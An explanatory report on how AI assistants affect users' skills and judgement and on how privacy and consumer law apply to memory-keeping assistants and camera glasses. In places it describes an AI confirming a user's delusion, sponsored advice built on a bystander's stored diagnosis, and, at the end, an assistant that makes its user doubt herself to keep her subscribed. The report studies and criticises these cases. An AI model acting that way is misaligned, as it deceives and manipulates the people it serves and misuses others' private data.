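Adults learning a skill for work may also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A random half had a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the group that had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27. That is about 15 percent of the marks, though the paper gives 17. The assistant group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The group without AI learned more on average even though four of its 26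 members ran out of time on the second task.

The largest gap was in debugging (finding and fixing errors), which is also the skill a person needs to catch an assistant's mistakes. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Among those with AI, scores varied greatly with how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
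|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

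The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so curiosity may explain both the questions and the scores. Still, the amount of help alone does not seem to determine how much people learn, since the two people at the top of the table got the same finished code as those who had the assistant write everything.

Some participants spent several minutes composing a single question, rereading the instructions as they wrote. Shen and Tamkin think this effort may have helped them learn, and expect larger losses with tools that don't require a question. Proactive advice doesn't require one, so when Ana's assistant volunteers an answer, she doesn't have to work out what she wanted to know.

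### Conflicting results from colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The marks appear without the doctor asking, so they are closer to proactive advice than a chatbot's answers are. Doctors also use the software for months, and their skill without it affects whether patients get cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. After its introduction, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent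 of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The before-and-after comparison leaves room for other explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried. The centres with the best detection rates beforehand also declined most, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about concluding that AI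 alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial designed to look for the same effect did not find it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

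| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last period. They had also gained up to two years of ordinary experience by then, which could hide a loss.

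Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they were unlikely to become dependent on it. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, so only one of the three colonoscopy studies suggests a loss of skill.

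### Which decisions people hand to Claude

The skills in these studies are very different from deciding whether to change jobs or how to answer a partner. Records of ordinary use show how often people hand over such decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

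A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, rating each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | When it arises | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user delegates moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
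| Action distortion | The user delegates decisions or actions that express values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common, and their rate varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

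Users usually asked for this help. In many conversations with potential for action distortion, they asked what to say to a partner or a date, received a complete message, and appeared to send it unchanged. A few came back and expressed regret, including in remarks the researchers summarise as "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell Claude.

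The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

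A company that trained its assistant to earn good ratings could therefore encourage the exchanges that most weaken its users' judgement. The researchers found only partial evidence of this risk when they tested a preference model, the software that scores replies during training. On 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, a standard model didn't favour such replies much, but it didn't discourage them either. The ratings also don't show whether the same users would have liked a more restrained answer less.

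These rates are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, but the researchers could not tell whether people had become more dependent or a different set of people had started leaving ratings. Because they examined each conversation separately, they also could not distinguish someone who asks an assistant to write one difficult message a year from someone who hasn't written her own in months.

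### Pauses, hints and explanations

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), an influential study of friction in AI advice, tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than the simpler approach of showing people an explanation for each recommendation. But the systems people trusted and preferred were not the ones they used best. A company that chose between designs by asking customers which they liked would therefore tend to drop cognitive forcing.

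The benefits also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort. People who dislike such effort are more likely to hand over their decisions, so a compulsory pause may do least for the people its supporters worry about most. Lower overreliance does not guarantee better decisions either. As in Ana's case, researchers also have to count the good advice that people reject.

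The trial with high-school students gives some support for hints. Bastani and others tested both ordinary GPT-4 and a tutor that guided students in steps. Liu and colleagues report that the tutor partly reduced the harm to later unaided work. Liu and colleagues' second experiment, in which participants who had the assistant said at the end how they had used it, also gives some support for hints.

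| Group | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers (189 people) | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification (82) | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it (37) | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI (277) | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had AI, but the hints may not be the reason. The 37 people in the third row left the assistant alone, so they worked unaided like the group that never had AI, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. People who leave an assistant alone apparently differ from the average participant, although the groups had similar scores on the test beforehand. People who ask for hints may differ too. To test whether hints make a difference, researchers would have to decide at random who gets hints and who gets answers. Liu and colleagues call it an open question whether an assistant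 that taught by asking questions would avoid the loss of persistence.

Buçinca and colleagues found that showing people explanations did less to prevent overreliance than forcing them to think, yet the programmers who asked for explanations scored far higher than those who only took the code. This may be because a person can skim an explanation that arrives with every recommendation, whereas she has to notice what she does not understand before she can ask a good question. If so, Ana would gain little from three paragraphs of reasons under each suggestion and more from an assistant that answers well when she asks why.

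Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin tested a delayed answer. The programmers who spent minutes on a question in effect delayed their own answers, but they used that time to think about the problem. If an assistant simply made Ana wait a minute, she might spend it reading something else. A delay seems more promising if she has to do something during it, such as write down her own view.

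Liu and colleagues doubt that interface changes can do much. They call measures such as shorter sessions or an assistant that asks questions "band-aids", because users would still be tempted to take the answer. They would rather developers trained assistants to value what users can later do without assistance. Developers could not then simply follow user ratings, because users reward complete answers in the moment.

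### If the adviser never leaves

All the trials of lost skill test people without the help they were used to. Someone who expects to keep her assistant for life could reasonably ask why she should care. *Who's in Charge?* takes a similar view of some skills. It does not count a sailor as disempowered if she forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation.

The arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose Ana gets so out of practice that she would get only 50 of 100 decisions right alone, down from 60. While the assistant is available, she still gets 80. If it is unavailable for a share *q* of her decisions, she gets

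80(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 80 − 30*q*

right out of 100. That stays above her original 60 until the assistant is missing for two-thirds of her decisions. Losing it at a bad moment could still hurt her, but ordinary outages are a weak reason to avoid relying on it.

She also becomes less able to catch its errors, and would now have been right in 10 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, instead of 12. With an AGI assistant that is right 99 times in 100, even her original skill would have helped her in fewer than one case in 100, and she would almost always do worse by overruling it. Any friction would be hard to justify on results alone.

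The Polish colonoscopies suggest one way this could be too optimistic. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was more than they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4 percent they had found before it was introduced. The gap between the assisted examinations and the earlier ones was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, and the same doubts about the comparison apply. But if the doctors had become less attentive, the software was partly making up for a loss it had caused. The calculation for Ana assumes that the assistant's 80 does not depend on how much attention she pays, but it might if she stops noticing things about her life that she would otherwise have told it.

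A more serious difficulty is that someone has to judge which decisions were right. Fractions have correct answers and a laboratory can examine a polyp, but whether Ana should take a job depends partly on what she wants. If she no longer works that out for herself, the assistant's behavioural model becomes the only standard for judging its advice, and she cannot tell whether it deserves its 99. *Who's in Charge?* makes an exception for such cases and counts a lost skill as disempowering when people need it to see their situation accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. The trials of lost skill described here did not measure people's ability to do these things.

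Ana might be able to keep in practice without making many more mistakes. If she decided 10 of her 100 matters without advice, she would expect to get two more wrong than if she had followed the assistant throughout. With the AGI assistant, the difference would be about four. She could also choose matters where a mistake is easy to undo. Nobody knows whether ten would be enough to maintain her judgement. The Polish doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

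The largest gap in the evidence is how years of using an assistant that offers advice unasked affect people's judgement. A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to receive advice unasked, only on request, or after they had stated their own view. Every few months, participants would spend a week without the assistant. Researchers would measure how well participants made decisions, whether they could explain what they wanted, and whether they still endorsed their choices a year later. A comparison group with no AI at all would be harder to maintain. In two early pilots by Shen and Tamkin, a quarter to a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

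## Is existing law enough?

Some of the limits reformers want are already law, although legislators wrote most of those laws with databases, telephones and websites in mind. Suppose Ana wears camera glasses while hosting friends for dinner, and one of them, David, says he has Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the bowel. The assistant in the glasses transcribes the conversation and saves "David has Crohn's disease". Three weeks later, while Ana is writing to David, the assistant suggests that she recommend a private clinic near his office, and the clinic has paid for that suggestion.

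How much of this is illegal depends on where they eat.

### Dinner in Amsterdam

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, exempts people who process personal data purely for personal or household purposes. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained how this exemption applies to camera glasses in its October *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). Under the statement, Ana is exempt if she shares a video only with family or friends, but not if she posts it on a public account or uses the glasses for work. David therefore has no GDPR claim against Ana for recording a private dinner, though national criminal law may still forbid it.

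The exemption does not cover the company. If a company analyses images of other people to answer the wearer's questions, the EDPB considers it a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process data. A controller has to inform bystanders itself and can't leave that to the wearer.

In the donated ChatGPT histories, the software had started nearly all the memory entries itself. A company whose product works this way will struggle to argue that it merely stores notes for Ana, as a cloud drive does, and that she makes the decisions.

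The company probably has to inform David during the dinner. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that ticket inspectors' body cameras collect data directly from passengers, so passengers must be informed at that moment. If the same reasoning applies to glasses, David should learn who is collecting his data and why. A blinking light doesn't give him that information, and he may not know it means the glasses are recording. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, cites a study by the German campaign group HateAid in which 61 percent of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. The EDPB suggests brighter lights, sounds, smartphone notifications and distinctive designs.

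### What the company may remember about David

The GDPR requires a controller to have a specific purpose, collect only the data it needs for that purpose, and keep the data no longer than necessary. Critics of sensing ask for this same data minimisation. But the company sets the purpose, and if it says the purpose is to remember Ana's social life, almost everything said at dinner becomes necessary.

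Health data has stronger protection. The company needs David's explicit consent or another exception from a short list, such as a medical emergency. Its own commercial interest is not an exception. Facts that people have manifestly made public are exempt, but telling five friends over dinner hardly counts as that. Storing the line about Crohn's disease is probably unlawful unless David agreed. The company couldn't easily avoid this rule by storing only clues, such as the name of his medicine, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection.

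David can also demand a copy of the data, correct it or have it erased. The law also requires the data to be accurate. In an example from Loomba and Leong's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend, and the assistant wrongly concludes that the user is no longer allergic. The paper also points out that a company can usually search the storage where it keeps saved memories, so it has less excuse for failing to correct or delete them than it would for facts inside a trained model.

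These rights work better for Ana than for David. She has an account, while he has to discover that the record exists, guess which company holds it, and prove that the David in Ana's notes is him. The company may ask him for more information to identify him, so he might have to send it a photograph before it can check whether it has any of him. It may also withhold parts of the file to protect Ana's privacy.

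Ana's right to export her data covers what she typed and what the device observed about her, but regulators have long read it as excluding conclusions the company drew from that data. Under this rule, she could take her sleep records to a competitor but would have no right to take the behavioural model built on them.

### The clinic's advertisement

Even if the company had a lawful reason to store information about David's illness, advertising would be a new purpose. The EDPB requires any new use to be compatible with the original one, and using a friend's diagnosis to sell a clinic's services is almost certainly not compatible. The company would again need David's explicit consent.

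Even if the user consents, EU consumer law requires the company to make the commercial purpose of a suggestion clear. The Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from targeting advertisements using profiles based on health data, but it defines platforms as services that spread users' content to the public. An assistant that speaks privately to one person may fall outside that definition.

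The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. To break the ban, an AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that noticeably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. Harm to someone else counts, so the ban could apply even though the assistant persuaded Ana and David paid the bill. But if the clinic is competent and only overpriced, the harm may be too small. The ban probably wouldn't cover an influence loop that sells Ana a useless but harmless supplement, although consumer law might prohibit the deception.

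A second ban, with the same requirement of significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Severe Crohn's disease may qualify as a disability, but being tired or having just quarrelled with a partner falls into none of these categories.

The Act's emotion rules leave a similar gap. The Act prohibits inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, whoever deploys such a system has to tell the people exposed to it. Its definition of emotion recognition excludes fatigue and pain, which the Act treats as physical states, and inferences from written words, which are not biometric data. Someone who uses the system for private purposes is not a deployer, so Ana doesn't have to tell David that her glasses are reading his mood. The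 company might have to, if a regulator decides that it is the deployer.

### What Europe has adopted and what is pending

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| EDPB statement on smart glasses | Adopted on October 13, not binding |
| Call by five EU states for a common position | Political request with no legal effect |
| Changes to the GDPR | Member states agreed their position in October, not yet law |
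| Norway's temporary ban on AI glasses | Announced on October 5, not yet law |
| Dutch court case to halt sales of Meta's glasses | Ruling expected by December 24 |

The EDPB's statement explains how regulators read the GDPR, but it adds no duties. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, notes that the statement doesn't name any manufacturer. The statement warns that companies will find it hard to get consent from bystanders. A company can process ordinary personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's interests, but the statement says this would be particularly difficult to demonstrate for training AI on bystanders' images.

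By contrast, the member states' text of the pending GDPR changes would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for training AI, according to Soares. The European Commission had proposed to pair this with an unconditional right to object, but the member states removed that right and kept the existing rule, which lets a company continue in some circumstances despite an objection. David would have to argue his case, and he could do so only if he knew that the glasses had recorded him. The changes will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt the same text.

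Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain asked for a coordinated position on glasses, citing face recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of gender violence. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen agreed in her response that safeguards were necessary but expressed confidence in the existing rules.

Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Its government wants to ban the glasses temporarily in selected places while an expert group advises on permanent rules, according to the digital ministry's press release *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller* (2026). The places include parks, beaches, shopping centres, schools and healthcare facilities (Slashdot's *Norway Plans Temporary Ban on Smart Glasses* (2026)). Private use would remain legal, so the ban would not affect Ana's dinner. The minister is open to exemptions for blind people (Teknisk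 Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller*). In late November the government was still drafting the bill, and several universities had started work on their own rules (Digi.no's *Universiteter jobber med forbud mot KI-briller* (2026)).

The Dutch case could have a larger effect sooner. A group of organisations, including the consumer association Consumentenbond, has asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, order changes to those already sold, and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. A week earlier, the Dutch privacy regulator had advised consumers to hold off on buying AI camera glasses for general use. German consumer organisations have sued Ray-Ban, arguing that it failed to tell buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law.

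### The same dinner in Chicago

American federal law allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents, and Ana can consent to recording her own dinner. Every state has its own law on recording conversations, and many date from the 1960s, as Ambrose points out. Illinois forbids secretly recording a private conversation unless everyone in it consents. If Ana held the dinner in Indiana, half an hour's drive away, her own consent would be enough.

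Continuous sensing can produce illegal recordings even where only one participant has to consent, as under federal law and in Indiana. If Ana leaves her glasses on the table and goes to the kitchen, they may record a conversation she isn't part of. That recording could be illegal because nobody in the conversation has consented. These laws were written mainly to protect speech and usually don't cover silent video.

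Illinois has an unusually strict law on biometric data. Before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must explain why in writing and get a written release. It must destroy the data once the data has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. David could sue without proving financial loss, for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The law applies to individuals as well as companies, so Ana has no equivalent of Europe's household exemption.

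But the law protects David's voiceprint, not what he says. If the software recognises his voice to label the transcript, the company needs his release. If the software gets his name from Ana saying "David, have some more", the company probably doesn't need one, even though the transcript contains the same sentence about his illness.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects the sentence itself, because it covers health information that a company collects or infers. Without consent, a company may collect such data only as needed to provide a service requested by the person the data is about. Ana, not David, requested the assistant, so her subscription can't justify storing his diagnosis. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, would not help him, because it covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and ordinarily not the maker of a consumer gadget. Ambrose suggests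 HIPAA's security rule as a model for glasses, which implies that someone would have to extend the rule to cover them.

California gives residents the right to see, correct and delete data held by larger companies. Loomba and Leong note that the state's law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so an assistant's conclusions can get the same protection as its user's statements. However, the right to delete covers only data that a company collected from the person making the request. If David asked the company to delete his diagnosis, it could argue that it collected that information from Ana.

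The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices such as disguised advertising. It could plausibly target a company whose assistant presents a paid recommendation for a clinic as neutral advice. Labelling the recommendation as paid makes the company much safer from FTC action, even if the assistant describes the alternatives unfairly.

### Companion laws and dependence

Laws on companion chatbots come closest to regulating users' relationships with AI assistants. New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. Some context-aware assistants fit that description, although the law excludes systems designed mainly to improve efficiency or provide technical help. The law requires companions to remind users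 at least every three hours of continuous interaction that they are not human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the company knows to be minors. Neither law requires an assistant to withhold a verdict, ask for the user's view first or help users keep their skills. Ana already knows her assistant is software, so reminding her would not do much.

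Chinese regulators have addressed dependence more directly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers could not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They would have to detect signs of dependence, intervene in serious cases, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and get separate consent to train models on users' interaction data. The draft indicates what the regulator wanted, but providers' exact duties depend on the final text.

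One drawback of the draft is that Ana's provider would have to monitor her moods and habits more closely to detect that she has become dependent. The draft would also be less relevant to an assistant that never pretends to be a friend but makes more and more of her decisions.

China's general privacy law, in force since 2021, already covers much of what happens at the dinner. It exempts personal and family affairs but requires companies to get separate consent for sensitive data such as medical information. If a company uses automated profiling for marketing, it must offer people either an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. This marketing rule would let Ana switch off the clinic's advertisement, if she recognised it as an advertisement.

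### Which proposed limits are already law

The table compares the proposed limits with EU law and gives the closest American rule among those above.

| Limit | EU law | Closest American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capture only what is needed | Required of companies, but private wearers are mostly exempt | Consent to sound recording, from one or all participants |
| Tell bystanders about recording | Required of companies, method left open | Illinois forbids secret recording of private conversations |
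| No face or voice recognition without consent | Required of companies, with narrow exceptions | Written release in Illinois |
| Let users see, correct and delete memories | Required | California's rights |
| Keep sensitive categories out of memory | Partly covered by the rules on sensitive data | Consent for health data in Washington |
| Expiry dates | Partly covered, with no fixed period | Three-year maximum for biometrics in Illinois |
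| Export of memories | Partly covered, excluding inferences | California's right to a portable copy |
| Disclose sponsorship | Required | FTC action against deception |
| Ban influence loops | Partly covered, if significant harm is likely | FTC action against deceptive tactics |
| Duty of loyalty | No general duty for assistants | Fiduciary law, if a court extended it |
| Protect adults' own judgement | Silent for ordinary personal assistants | New York's reminders, which address a different problem |
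| Stop memory from overriding an instruction | Silent | Contract or consumer law, if the product breaks a promise |

Existing law covers the data an assistant records about people more thoroughly than the advice it gives them. Privacy law affects advice indirectly, since an assistant can't recommend a clinic based on an illness it never stored. But an assistant that lawfully knows everything Ana has told it can use that knowledge in ways that no privacy rule was written to cover.

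### Should a memory count as a cookie?

Keeping memory on the user's device may bring it under an additional rule, even though local storage seems more private. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies* that EU law could treat local AI memory like cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads it from there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested.

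Zhang and Zhu apply three criteria: a memory consists of information, it is on the user's own equipment, and the assistant both stores it and reads it later. Memory also serves the same purposes as tracking cookies, such as recognising users, personalising a service and analysing behaviour. On this reading, no new law is necessary, because the directive's rule does not mention cookies and regulators already apply it to other tracking technologies.

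The comparison works quite well for Ana's own data. If she tells her assistant to remember her penicillin allergy, storing it is arguably necessary for something she requested. If the assistant records when she is tired without being asked, or a sponsor's software reads the file, the company would need her consent. This would reverse the usual practice of storing data first and letting users delete it later.

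The directive does little for David. It protects the owner of the device, so Ana's consent would satisfy it even if the memory is about David's bowel. Consent may also become meaningless if assistants ask for it the way websites do. Zhang and Zhu cite research that counted 22 legal requirements for a valid cookie banner, most of which nobody could properly assess because of the way the web is built. An assistant that updates its memory every hour can't ask each time, so companies would probably ask for all the consent at once, on a single set-up screen.

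A worse problem is that the extra consent rule could push companies to keep memories on their own servers. A company that stores them on Ana's phone must comply with the rule, but one that keeps everything in its own cloud may avoid it. The GDPR applies to personal data in both places. Zhang and Zhu warn that the difference could discourage storage on the phone, which is the more private design. They propose using the pending reform to extend an exception for explicitly requested services to agents' memories. That seems sensible if the exception covers only memories that the user can see and that serve no one else's purposes. A company that wanted to use memories for advertising or training would still have to ask permission, wherever it kept them.

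### How to check that companies comply

The FTC has punished companies for failures that an AI assistant could repeat. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, cite its case against Amazon over Alexa as showing that a company must respect users' wishes to delete their data and keep it out of training, and its settlement with General Motors as showing that it must not secretly collect and disclose data from connected services. These cases usually begin after the harm is done, so someone has to test the product to catch problems earlier.

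Regulators can start by testing products from outside the company. Hamburg's privacy authority published a technical report on Ray-Ban Meta glasses in September 2026. Rijo reports that the authority found empty database tables for faces in Meta's app. The Dutch regulator examined six models before giving its advice. Such tests can find dormant functions before a company switches them on, but the results go out of date with the next software update and reveal little about what happens on the company's servers.

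A deletion test can use invented people, as FORGETMENOT did. A regulator has an advantage over researchers because the GDPR lets it demand access to a company's data and equipment. It could mention an unusual illness in 50 test accounts, delete it, question the assistants a month later, and then search the servers for the original wording. It would need both steps because an assistant might not mention a copy that still exists, and the search could miss a summary that describes the illness in other words.

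The Digital Services Act gives approved independent researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines, but not a general right to study private assistants. Researchers can ask users to donate their files, as the ChatGPT studies did. Companies decide what their download tools include, so users may have to formally request the rest. Legislators could extend researcher access to large assistants and have researchers work with fictitious accounts or consenting users, so that nobody has to hand over their friends' private information.

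Sponsored advice needs a different kind of record. Hahn and Alva want companies to be able to reconstruct which data an agent accessed, which tools it called and why. For the clinic, a useful log would show:

- what triggered the suggestion and which memories the assistant used
- who paid, and how much depended on Ana's response
- which alternatives the assistant considered and how it described them
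- whether it had changed its timing or wording because of her earlier reactions

The log would contain sensitive data, so Ana could keep the full version encrypted under her control while the company gives auditors a version without names. The company could also falsify the log or leave things out, but auditors can check it by running the same requests with sponsorship switched on and off. Suppose 200 invented patients ask about treatment in each condition, and the assistant recommends the clinic 30 times without sponsorship and 60 times with it. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Provided the company couldn't recognise the test accounts, the auditors would know that sponsorship had changed the advice, even if the log showed nothing suspicious.

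Penalties have to be large enough to make breaking the law unprofitable. A company could easily pay Illinois's $1,000 to one guest, but a class action for 100,000 guests could cost it $100 million. European regulators can order a company to delete unlawfully assembled training data, and sometimes the model too, according to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a summary of a 2024 EDPB opinion. A company that collected dinner conversations to improve its AI could lose more from deleting the model than from paying a fine.

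### Is the claim that existing law suffices true?

Ambrose, who thinks special rules for glasses are premature, and Virkkunen are most convincing about secret recording and stored data in the EU. Existing law already prohibits a company from building an advertising profile from David's illness without asking him. But he has no way to find out that it has happened, so better warnings and regular tests would help him more than another prohibition. Even Norway's ban, which looks easy to enforce, depends on people recognising the glasses, and 65 percent of adults in HateAid's study could not confidently tell them from ordinary ones.

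The claim is weaker in the United States, where David's protection varies by state. The federal privacy law that Ambrose wants could remove that variation, but it would help David only if it also covered people who never signed up for the service.

Existing law is not enough for advice in Europe either. Suppose Ana agrees to everything her assistant stores, and the assistant has no sponsors and never lies. It learns that she keeps her subscription when she feels unable to decide things alone, so it phrases its suggestions to make her doubt herself. The GDPR would require a lawful basis for using her data, and the AI Act would apply if someone could prove manipulative techniques and significant harm. Without that proof, no rule described here clearly requires the company to put Ana's interests ahead of its renewal rate.
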